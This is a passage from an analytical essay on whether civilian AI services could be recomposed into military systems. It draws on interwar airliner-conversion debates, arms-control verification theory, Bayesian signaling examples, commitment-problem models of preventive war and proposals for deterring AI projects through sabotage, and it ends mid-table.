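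The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, discussed how to do this. France made a detailed proposal that April, recorded in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). France argued that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one, so it proposed that international bodies own all transport aircraft above a certain size and that the League be able to requisition them against an aggressor. Countries could keep smaller civil aircraft.

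France left the size limits blank and conceded that the conference might have to limit engine power as well as weight. Under the plan, member states would divide the orders for new aircraft according to their industrial capacity, so each country would keep its own aircraft factories. The proposal did much less about the ability to build bombers than about finished airliners.

Governments did share a good deal of information about their civil aviation. The American reply in the League of Nations' *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932) reports 10,673 civil airplanes at the start of that year. Most of those that officials had classified were open-cockpit planes with three seats or fewer. Only 885 were landplanes with closed cabins and at least five seats, the type most likely to serve as bombers. A rival that counted every civil airplane as a potential bomber would have arrived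 at a number twelve times as large. According to the reply, the American government did not ask whether civil aircraft had features useful in war.

Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar of international relations, proposed in 1934 that the League should have its own air force, starting with about 1,000 fighters. Some of its members would watch airports throughout Europe for signs of conversion, which would shorten the detection delay, and having the fighters ready in advance would shorten the response time. Noel Baker expected the fighters to defeat converted airliners easily because the airliners would be greatly inferior. But he took makeshift bombers seriously enough to suggest that the League might use them itself, as a last resort, against an aggressor that refused to stop bombing cities.

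The negotiations failed for several reasons. In February 1933, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*, Britain proposed abolishing military aviation and controlling civil aviation, but the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. In April the United States, Canada, Argentina and Japan declared that they could not accept such control outside Europe. Britain wanted to keep some bombers to police remote regions, which caused a "storm" at Geneva in May, according to another report, *War from Air*.

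Fear that civil aircraft could be put to military use made it harder to ban bombers. In July 1934 the foreign secretary, John Simon, told Parliament that governments generally thought it impractical to abolish military aviation without effective measures against the misuse of civil aviation, and that they had not agreed on any such measures (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1934). The following June, Anthony Eden said he saw no useful purpose in pressing for the talks to resume (Hansard, 1935).

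When war came, no country bombed its enemies with fleets of converted airliners. Germany used Junkers 52 transports as bombers in Spain and Poland, but they did not come from its airlines. By the late 1930s most airliners were too slow to survive against fighters, because airlines valued fuel economy over the speed that air forces wanted in a bomber. A few were fast, including two American models that did well in the 1934 air race from England to Australia. Since no country tried mass conversion, the case against it rests on the design of the aircraft rather than their combat record.

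In *The Shadow of the Airliner* (2013), Holman calls the converted airliner "a mirage" but finds that it affected debates about disarmament and rearmament. People stopped worrying about it only after rearmament began in earnest in 1935, when the growing number of purpose-built bombers made it irrelevant.

Germany's aircraft industry turned out to be a greater danger than its airliners. Gilli and Gilli cite a historian's judgment that in the 1930s Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to being among the technological leaders in three years. That judgment probably understates Germany's starting point, since its civil aircraft had already sold well abroad. Imports also helped. Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 aircraft engines, and that the French embassy had pointed out how easily such engines could power bombers. With its civilian factories, engineers and components,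 Germany could build an air force much faster than a country without them, but it still took years.

The same may be true of AI. A finished freight service could make a poor military planner, while the engineers, data centers and foundation model behind it could produce a good one. But software is easier to convert than an airliner in one respect, because converting it doesn't take it out of civilian use. A government can copy a freight model and train the copy on army data while the civilian service runs as before.

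## What a rival can infer from the way AI is built

A country can convert a copy of a freight model to military use without changing the civilian service, so a rival may notice nothing. The rival has to judge from what it can see, such as which AI services the country has, how its companies build them and who uses them. This is often poor evidence, because military and civilian uses of AI can look alike, and a peaceful state and an aggressive one may build their AI the same way for the same commercial reasons.

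### The example of 3D printing

Jervis asked whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The political scientist Tristan Volpe asked the prior question of whether they can tell military programs from civilian ones, using 3D printing in nuclear programs as his case. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. Nuclear companies in the United States, Russia and China have adopted the technology for reactor parts, and American weapons laboratories have adopted it too. An inspector can often guess what an ordinary factory makes from its molds and special tools, but can't do the same with a printer, because only the file changes from one product to another.

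Volpe argues that a new technology affects the security dilemma only if it makes weapons easier to produce. 3D printing might not, since states have long been able to make parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in simple machine shops. If it does, the danger depends on how well outsiders can distinguish civilian from military use. If they cannot do so at all, every civilian investment looks like a step toward a bomb, and rivals have strong reasons to arm or attack. Peaceful programs can grow without alarming anyone when the distinction is clear.

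In between, a state that wants a bomb can hide its work among civilian activities, and a peaceful state has trouble proving that it doesn't want one. Volpe imagines an inspector who searches a nuclear fuel company's computers and finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere. The company says the file belongs to an experiment unrelated to weapons.

3D printing might also help a peaceful state, because manufacturers already put sensors in their printers, and the sensor records could show what a factory had been making. Volpe offered all this as hypotheses, since there was no public proof that any weapons program relied on 3D printing.

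Like the printer, an orchestration layer can serve a hospital or an army camp, depending on its instructions and data. Its logs could help a peaceful government show what it had been doing. But nuclear inspectors can also measure enriched uranium and plutonium, which a bomb needs and a printer cannot supply. Military AI has no ingredient as rare and as easy to measure. The nearest equivalents are military data and the interfaces that connect software to weapons.

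### Distinguishability and civil-military integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the idea to modern weapons in general and added another dimension. They rate a technology's distinguishability by its physical features, how developers make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a state can convert it. Battleships rate highly because merchant ships do not carry heavy guns and armor. When distinguishability is low, a government needs much more information to know whether a rival is keeping an arms control agreement.

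The added dimension is civil-military integration, which depends on how many uses a technology has and how easily people can add more. An inspector who checks one application of a widely used technology may learn secrets about many others, so governments resist inspections. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft, and states have accepted such visits.

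Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest where distinguishability is low and civil-military integration is high, a combination they call the "dead zone". Governments there need intrusive inspections but have the most to lose by allowing them. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies to test the theory. Five changed category over time, which made 29 episodes.

| Category | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
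|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | 16 | 16, including 3 imposed on defeated states | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

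States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology's military and civilian uses were easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the other 11. The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Vaynman and Volpe did the coding themselves, however, and some of it involved discretion. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 are both rated as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones, but they place chemical technology in the low-integration category and biotechnology in the dead zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, so each placement fits the outcome better than the ratings alone would justify. The overall pattern is strong enough to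 survive a few doubtful cases, but it is not an independent test.

Rockets show that the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. By 1962, American intelligence had found the main Soviet space launch sites but could not separate the civilian program from the military one, because both used the same boosters and facilities. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, largely because the United States wanted to inspect both military and civilian sites and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The superpowers had moved their missiles underground to protect them rather than to reassure each other, but the move helped American analysts tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, and American negotiators stopped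 asking for inspections.

Peaceful uses of space technology became harder to distinguish from hostile ones over the same years. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials worried about Soviet space stations, and Soviet officials about the Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Most AI services would not qualify for this dataset, which leaves out components, logistics, means of production, and technologies that only improve other weapons. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate twelve excluded technologies, and ten of them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, fall in the dead zone. Railroads, which worried the British army in 1903, also fall there. But states have never seriously tried to limit most of these technologies, because everyone gains from them. The lack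 of a treaty on freight software would therefore be weak evidence that the difficulty of telling its uses apart had prevented one.

### Where AI services fall

The table below rates the parts of a military system assembled from AI services against Vaynman and Volpe's criteria. The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Part | Distinguishability | Civil-military integration | Reason |
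|---|---|---|---|
| Freight optimizer | Low | High | Loading and routing are much the same for food and ammunition |
| Design service | Low for most jobs | High | Most engineering is common to both, but designing a warhead is not |
| Network security service | Low | High | The same search for flaws serves defense and attack |
| Planning service | Low | High | Civilian and military projects both need schedules and alternatives |
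| Foundation model | Low | High | One model can support all of these services |
| Orchestration layer | Low | High | Its purpose depends on its instructions, tools and data |
| Link to military data | High, once found | Low | Few civilian services need army stock records or live drone video |
| Targeting interface | High, once found | High in the armed forces, low elsewhere | Civilians do not match targets with missile units |
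| Combined military system | High, once found | High | It has both military links and widely used civilian parts |

A freight optimizer may be indistinguishable from its military counterpart. If it has to move 500 tons from a factory to a port by Friday, the schedule may be the same whether the crates contain canned soup or artillery shells. But no civilian customer needs a targeting interface like Maven's, which officers use to go from a detected object to a strike order.

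However, a targeting interface is harder to find than a battleship, even though both are easy to recognize once found. The interface runs on a classified network, where a satellite cannot photograph it. Outsiders know what Maven does largely because the Pentagon has demonstrated it in public.

Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had the same trouble with machine tools. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the inspectors were ordered to separate general-purpose machines from those made especially for war material, such as gun lathes. But many machines could do both kinds of work, and one firm made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep coming back, often without warning. The targeting interface in the table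 is like a gun lathe, and the freight optimizer is like a general-purpose lathe.

Fast conversion from civilian to military use makes AI services even harder to distinguish. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to AI and predict that people could convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, because models can learn new tasks without new hardware. This is plausible for adapting a model but not for building a whole military system, since the Pentagon spent years connecting Maven to its data. A rival may therefore have very little time to notice a change in the model but much longer to notice the work of integrating it into a military system.

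Hickey reaches a similar conclusion by tracing a foundation model from its inputs to its capabilities, uses and deployment. The computing power that runs climate models can also run war simulations, and a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. Military and civilian uses overlap at every stage, but a state that deploys a model with its forces has to connect it to military equipment and test it there, which takes time and may leave evidence. Hickey also notes that foundation models could help analysts find such evidence in large amounts of data, although they also make false information easier to produce.

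The combined system is therefore easier to identify as military than most of its parts, but a rival sees ordinary services until those parts are assembled. After that, it could recognize the system if it found the military data and the targeting interface, though the system may already be working by then.

Even then, the civilian parts keep their civilian uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces increasingly rely on public cloud computing, foundation models and civilian researchers. Under the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, but it is unclear how this rule applies to a model or data center that serves both hospitals and an army.

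### Why building services is a weak signal

If a country builds its AI as hundreds of bounded services instead of a unified agent, a rival probably can't tell from that alone whether the country plans to use it for war. A peaceful country might choose this design because small models cost less to run, companies can test and sell each service separately, and customers want software that does a defined job. A country that planned to use its AI for war would have the same kinds of companies and customers, and its army might also find so many well-tested parts useful.

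In many countries, businesses, not the government, make most of these design choices. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* observes that civilian developers may know their products have military uses but do not design with those uses in mind. This makes it harder for arms control experts to anticipate misuse. It also means that a rival can infer a good deal from the design of a freight service about what shipping companies wanted, but little about what the defense ministry wants.

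A rival may not find a narrow system reassuring. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go better than any human and did nothing else. But according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. They were interested in what the company's success implied about the United States, despite the program's narrow task.

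### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

Imagine 1,000 states, of which 300 have a plan to turn their AI services into a military system. Before looking at a particular state's AI, a rival thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the state has such a plan. If 90% of the states with a plan build AI services, that is 270 states. If 95% of the 700 states without a plan also build services, that is 665. Of the 935 states that build services, 270 have a military plan:

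Probability of a plan, after seeing services = 270 / (270 + 665) = 0.29

Seeing a state build AI as narrow services barely changes a rival's estimate of whether that state is peaceful, because such services are very common everywhere and only slightly more common among peaceful states.

Now suppose a state opens its orchestration layer to foreign inspectors, who can see which services it connects and what data they use. Perhaps 60% of peaceful states would agree to this and only 10% of those with a military plan. That makes 420 peaceful states and 30 with a plan:

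Probability of a plan, after seeing an open orchestration layer = 30 / (30 + 420) = 0.07

The table also shows what the rival should conclude from the opposite observations. Each row starts again from 0.30.

| What the rival sees | Chance if there is a plan | Chance if there is no plan | Probability of a plan afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state builds services | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| The state does not build services | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
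| The state opens its orchestration layer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| The state keeps it closed | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The second row favors services. With these numbers, a state that built a unified agent would look considerably more suspicious than one that built services, because the choice would be unusual and states with a plan would make it twice as often as states without one. But that result depends on the difference between two small guesses, 0.10 and 0.05, and nobody has a sample of states from which to measure either. If both were 0.05, the probability would stay at 0.30.

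Keeping the orchestration layer closed raises the probability to 0.49, but 40% of the peaceful states keep it closed too. They might want to protect trade secrets or simply dislike foreign inspectors. Offering inspections would therefore help the states that accept them and harm the reputation of the peaceful states that refuse.

### Costly signals

Opening the orchestration layer is an example of a costly signal, an action that reveals something about a state's intentions because it would cost a state with other intentions more. A declaration that the country's AI is peaceful costs almost nothing, so an aggressive government can make the same declaration. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an article by Quek, divides costly signals according to when the sender pays and whether its later behavior changes the bill:

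- A sunk cost is one that the sender pays immediately, whatever it does later.
- An installment cost is one that the sender pays later, also whatever it does.
- Tying hands means that the sender pays only if it breaks its commitment.
- A reducible cost is one that the sender pays immediately but can partly recover later, depending on what it does.

Patell and Guest apply this scheme to a United States whose AI might let it threaten other countries' survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would reassure nobody. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it will accept these costs, wait until it is strong enough and then act. A penalty for breaking the commitment works better in principle, but it has to exceed what an aggressive state could gain, which may be enormous. A reducible cost, such as money that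 the state gets back if it keeps the commitment, has to exceed that gain too.

Companies profit from building services, so doing so is hardly a sacrifice. But a state that opens the orchestration layer gives away some commercial secrets, and if it has a military plan, it also risks exposing that plan. The signal is informative because of this extra risk. A rival would learn nothing from a large expense that fell equally on states with and without such a plan.

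The signal fails if a state can fake it. An aggressive government could show inspectors one orchestration layer and keep another for its army. If this raises the share of states with a plan that are willing to open a layer to inspectors from 10% to 50%, an open layer lowers the probability that a state has a plan only from 0.30 to 0.26.

A state's intentions can also change after it sends an honest signal. New leaders may take office, or the old ones may develop new ambitions once they have more power. Suppose a rival's estimate that the state has a military plan has fallen to 0.07, but the rival sees a 20% chance that a peaceful state will adopt one within ten years. Its estimate for the end of that period is then about 0.25, so inspections are worth much only if they continue.

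Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. Rivals will probably be unsure whether AI can provide overwhelming power, whether the United States will get that power and whether it would abuse it. A state may then only need to reduce their fear somewhat. A military logistics system assembled from AI services is also a much smaller prize than world domination, so ordinary penalties and lost trade could matter more.

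Governments still have to choose their signals carefully. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* notes that costly signals create tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and can confuse some audiences. How well they work also depends on the technology, since it is less obvious what visiting foreign officers should count in an orchestration layer than in a missile arsenal.

### When services or missing parts would be better evidence

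Building AI as services would be a stronger signal of peaceful intent if it made military plans harder to carry out. For example, a country might train only small, specialized models and rely on foreign companies for several services that it could not quickly replace. Its army would find it slow and expensive to recombine these services for military use, while its hospitals and shipping companies might manage well enough. If 60% of peaceful states would accept this arrangement but only 30% of states with a military plan would, a rival that saw it could lower its estimate of the probability that the country has such a plan from 0.30 to 0.18.

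Most separate AI services are not hard to combine, because developers can merge some teams of AI agents into a single model, as Li did. A government could therefore encourage separate services in peacetime and combine them when a crisis began. The separation would be good evidence for a rival only if it were hard to undo, which is difficult to achieve with software.

A rival might also look for links that only a military system needs. If a country's services have no access to army stock records, no live drone video and no connection to weapons, they are probably not yet a military system. But failing to find these links is evidence that they are absent only if the rival would have had a good chance of finding them if they existed.

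Suppose for simplicity that every state with a military plan has built a hidden link to military data and no other state has. If inspectors detect 80% of such links and find none in a particular state, the probability that it has a plan falls from 0.30 to 0.08. If they detect 20%, the probability falls only to 0.26. In practice, even a thorough search is less conclusive, because some states with a plan will not have built the link yet, and engineers can add one after the inspectors leave.

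Patell and Guest explain that a rival has to believe two claims about a country's most capable AI. One is that the systems the rival knows about lack the dangerous abilities or will not use them. The other is that the country has no such systems that the rival does not know about. Inspecting a known orchestration layer could support the first claim but cannot establish the second.

Ordinary intelligence gathering may fill some of the gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states will often trust their intelligence agencies to find the important military facilities, and so may see no need to check civilian computing. It adds that some dangerous uses of AI may not need an easily detected facility. The absence of sensors, bases and exercises would therefore be fairly good evidence against a large targeting system, but not against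 a small team planning cyberattacks.

Armed forces could also make their AI easier to recognize. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe point out that military AI on its own hardware and isolated networks could produce signs that monitors can detect, as silos did for missiles. This separation would help a rival identify the systems a government acknowledges, but it would also make a secret system on civilian computers more useful to a government that wanted to cheat.

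### Why a rival may discount good evidence

Secrecy makes a rival's failure to see a military system weaker evidence that none exists. Armed forces normally classify their targeting systems, their data and sometimes the existence of a program. If a state would hide any military system it had, a rival would see only civilian services whether or not such a system existed. Vaynman and Volpe add in their chapter that the openness of commercial AI does not remove suspicion, because a government could use visible civilian progress as cover for military work.

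Existing hostility has a similar effect. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. When a government's words and actions conflict, these audiences generally believe the actions, but restraint may not improve their opinion much. In the example above, a rival that started at 0.30 would end at 0.07 after seeing the open orchestration layer, while one that started at 0.80 would end at 0.40 after seeing the same layer.

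Someone also has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, not technical calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

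Opponents of a complete test ban later emphasized that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but it would have been hard to use without leaving other evidence. Opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. In a debate about AI, people could argue the same way about a secret second orchestration layer. Inspectors could make one less likely but could never completely rule it out, and a defense ministry that plans for the worst case could keep preparing as if it existed.

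## When expected military use gives a rival reason to act early

A rival that suspects a hidden military plan can wait for better evidence, but if the plan is real, the rival will be weaker by the time it gets that evidence. This gives it a preventive motive, a reason to act now because it expects the other side to be stronger later. Whether that leads to war depends on how likely, large and sudden the change in strength would be, and on the losses a war would cause.

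### Why a promise of restraint may not help

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree about who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, a country with an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If they split whatever they are disputing roughly 80 to 20, both avoid the losses of a war.

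In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why such a settlement can fail when power is shifting. Suppose two countries share the income from a strait equally, and one is about to turn its freight, cyber and planning services into a much better military system. The rising country promises to keep sharing equally. Once it is stronger, it can demand most of the income, and its neighbor will have to agree because fighting would now go badly. This is called the commitment problem, because no court can enforce the old promise and a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength.

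A rival can have reason to act early even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken about the other. In Jervis's security dilemma, states worry because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Fearon's declining state may understand the rising state perfectly and expect no invasion, but fear the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. A rival could therefore believe that a government is peaceful and still expect it to bargain harder once it has recomposed its AI services.

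German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power for this kind of reason. A stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary without attacking anyone. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

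### The condition for fighting now

Suppose the strait produces income worth 1 in each period, and let:

- p be the declining state's chance of winning a war now
- q be its chance from the next period on
- d be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1
- c be its cost of war in each period, as a share of the income

An income of 1 in every period is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d).

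The calculation rests on three assumptions. A war settles the dispute permanently, so the winner keeps all the income. The rising state can concede everything today, which gives the declining state a payoff of 1. From the next period on, the declining state gets only what it could obtain by fighting, because the rising state, now stronger, takes the rest.

Value of fighting now = (p − c)/(1 − d)

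Value of waiting = 1 + d(q − c)/(1 − d)

Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that the declining state fights now if:

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c)

Fearon's own version is equivalent but counts the cost of war as a single sum.

In an invented example, p is 0.5, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0.11. If the other state recomposes its services, the rival's chance of winning falls by 0.3. An unsure rival multiplies 0.3 by the probability it gives to recomposition. The table takes that probability from the earlier example of what a rival can infer, where it was 0.29 after the rival saw ordinary AI services and 0.07 after it saw an orchestration layer open to inspectors.

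| Believed probability of recomposition | Expected q | p − dq | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 4.00 | 4.60 | Wait |
| 0.07 | 0.479 | 0.069 | 4.00 | 4.41 | Wait |
| 0.29 | 0.413 | 0.128 | 4.00 | 3.82 | Fight |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 4.00 | 1.90 | Fight |

The rival's choice changes when its probability estimate crosses about 0.22. In this example, opening the orchestration layer prevents a war. Building AI as services does not prevent it, because that lowered the rival's estimate only from 0.30 to 0.29, which is still above the threshold.

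Changing the assumptions can reverse these results. If the rising state lets its rival keep only half of today's income, the right-hand side falls to 0.06, and a 0.07 probability of recomposition is enough for war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps what avoiding war saves. If war destroys a tenth of the income and the other numbers stay the same, the declining state in Powell's version fights only if it thinks recomposition is at least 60% likely. An estimate of 0.29 is therefore dangerous if the stronger state would take all it could get, but fairly harmless if it would leave its neighbor a good share, and the neighbor has to guess which it would do.

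### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell shows that war follows when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size.

Suppose each period is a year and the rival is certain that its chance of winning will drop by the full 0.3, spread over five equal yearly steps. In the first year the chance falls from 0.50 to 0.44, and p − dq is 0.104, just below 0.11. That figure is lower in every later year, so the rival never has reason to fight. If the drop takes four years, the first year's figure is 0.1175 and the rival fights. To keep the peace, even at the slower pace, the rising state has to let its rival have 94% of the income in the first year and 70% in the fifth, before it can start to use its strength.

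This comparison favors services if they take years to assemble. A unified agent that could plan and run a war as soon as it was finished might cause the whole drop at once. A country that had to join its services one by one would give its rival time to adjust and bargain. But a unified agent would also need weapons, military data and trained units. If those take five years to acquire, the shift is gradual with either design. Building services instead of a unified agent slows the shift only if joining the software is the slowest part of the work.

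The advantage disappears if assembly is fast. A great power that already has weapons and trained units might need a year or less to connect its services to them, and the whole drop would then fall within one period. A much better orchestrator could have the same effect. Services therefore offer the least reassurance of this kind when they belong to the countries most able to fight a major war.

Cyber operations could be faster still. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another sudden shift, because a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side the chance to strike. In Fearon's one-period model, if each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, no peaceful division is stable once striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon thinks that leaders rarely face such an extreme choice, but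 that a smaller first-strike advantage can make other disputes harder to settle.

The preventive motive also disappears once the shift is complete. When the rival's chance has fallen to 0.2 and stays there, p − dq is only 0.02, and the rival does better by accepting worse terms. Any preventive action therefore has to come within its warning time, before the new system works. This gives a government that plans to recompose its services reason to hide the work and finish quickly, and a rival that understands this has reason to act on weaker evidence.

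Patell and Guest suggest that a rival may be easier to reassure if it expects to catch up, since the other state then needs to show restraint only until the balance changes again. But a temporary lead also gives the leader a preventive motive. If its chance of winning is 0.8 now and will return to 0.5 next year, p − dq for the leader is 0.35, far above 0.11, so it may want to settle the dispute before its lead ends.

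Powell also describes a reason to fight that requires no shift in power. A state may find that defending itself forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose the rival keeps half of the strait's income in peacetime, or 0.5 per period, but has to maintain extra defenses because its neighbor could recompose civilian services into military capability at any time. War would leave the rival an average of 0.4 per period, so it prefers war if the defenses cost more than 0.1 per period and war would make them unnecessary. The services remain convertible for as long as they exist, so the rival might always have to bear this cost.

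### Abundance

Drexler replies that AI could make war a much worse choice than it is now. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he imagines the world's resources growing a thousandfold. Countries would then care less about whether they got 50% or 90% of the total, and more about not losing the expansion.

Drexler explains in a note to the essay that this assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. For a country that keeps a 50% share of resources, the thousandfold expansion is worth ln(1,000), or 6.9. Raising its share from 50% to 90% is worth ln(1.8), or 0.59, about a twelfth as much. Drexler adds that the argument concerns a single large move, not a series of small steps. If the growth comes gradually, the country has less to lose at any one time, but raising its share from 50% to 90% is worth just as much.

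In the strait example, abundance works by raising c. A rival that puts the probability of recomposition at 0.29 no longer has reason to fight if c is above 0.28. If the rival is certain of recomposition, c has to reach 0.4. At that level, it would get nothing from a later war, so waiting gives it only one period of full concessions, which is worth 1, the same as fighting now.

But c is a share of the prize. If AI makes the prize and the damage from war both a thousand times larger, c does not change. Abundance therefore prevents war only if war would destroy a larger share of what the two countries could have. That is plausible if prosperity comes to depend on data centers and chip factories that are easy to wreck. Who will receive the new wealth also matters. A declining state that expects its stronger neighbor to take nearly all of it has little to gain from keeping the peace.

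Nuclear weapons already make c very large for some countries. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This should also limit what the stronger state can demand in peacetime. The danger from recomposed services is probably greater for countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes too small for a nuclear threat to be believable.

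### Uncertainty

Drexler's other reply is that nobody can be confident of winning a contest in advanced AI, so gambling on dominance is foolish. *Coercive Cooperation* illustrates this with invented payoffs, in which both sides get 95 if they cooperate, while a successful bid for dominance gives the winner 100 and the loser −100. With these numbers, a state that can get cooperation should gamble on dominance only if its chance of winning is above 97.5%.

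The same payoffs make cooperation fragile. If one side is sure the other will cooperate, it gains 5 by seeking dominance anyway. If it expects the other to seek dominance, cooperating means a loss of 100. Drexler answers that advanced defenses could make dominance unattainable, and that states would cooperate once they understood this and had confidence in each other. But he concedes that under deep uncertainty, building forces for deterrence looks the same as seeking superiority. He also remarks that the small gap between his payoffs of 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and recovering sacred territory.

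Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also increase fear. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a government with incomplete evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better information or attack, and it may decide that war would be less bad than permanent subordination. If each side knows that the other reasons this way, both have reason to move first. The intelligence may also be poor. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models.

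Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She expects the danger to be greatest during a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and thinks faster, more open development could be safer because it would end that uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, another contributor, considers speed itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. When services are assembled into a military capability, speed reduces this uncertainty only if rivals can see what is happening. Fast assembly in secret leaves rivals uncertain and also encourages the neglect of safety that concerns Brundage.

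Governments are uncertain now. The retired American general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

Whether doubt calms a rival depends on what the rival would otherwise believe. The danger that Patell and Guest discuss arises only if AI provides overwhelming power and the United States gets that power and abuses it. If the rival gives each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is only 0.125. Doubt helps here because the rival might otherwise have expected the worst. With ordinary AI services, most governments may have no plan to recompose them, and a rival that knew this would be calm. Doubt would then raise the rival's estimate of the danger from zero, perhaps above the 0.22 that leads to war in the example.

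### Sabotage instead of war

A rival might try to damage the other side's AI instead of starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to attack one another's bids for superintelligence, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Ideally, no state attempts AI dominance, because each knows that its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Sabotage could begin covertly, with missiles only as a last resort.

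The argument depends on a rival having something to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They think the clearest activity to forbid is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

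Joining services for military logistics gives a rival no clear event to treat as a red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence needs red lines that outsiders can monitor, that governments communicate clearly, and that relate to an unwanted action. Connecting a freight service to army records is closely related to military use, but satellites cannot detect it. Outsiders could more easily monitor large data centers, but these may serve civilian users such as hospitals.

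In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call one version of this difficulty "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. They also argue that developers could spread their computing among many sites and rebuild what an attacker destroyed. A reply posted under their essay defends MAIM, but only for projects that require vast, centralized computing. Training a foundation model may require that, but not every service built on one does.

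The table applies this reasoning to the parts of a recomposed system. The entries are judgments, since no country has tried such a campaign.

| Target | What an attack might stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data center training a foundation model | The next model, perhaps for months | Existing models and the services that use them |
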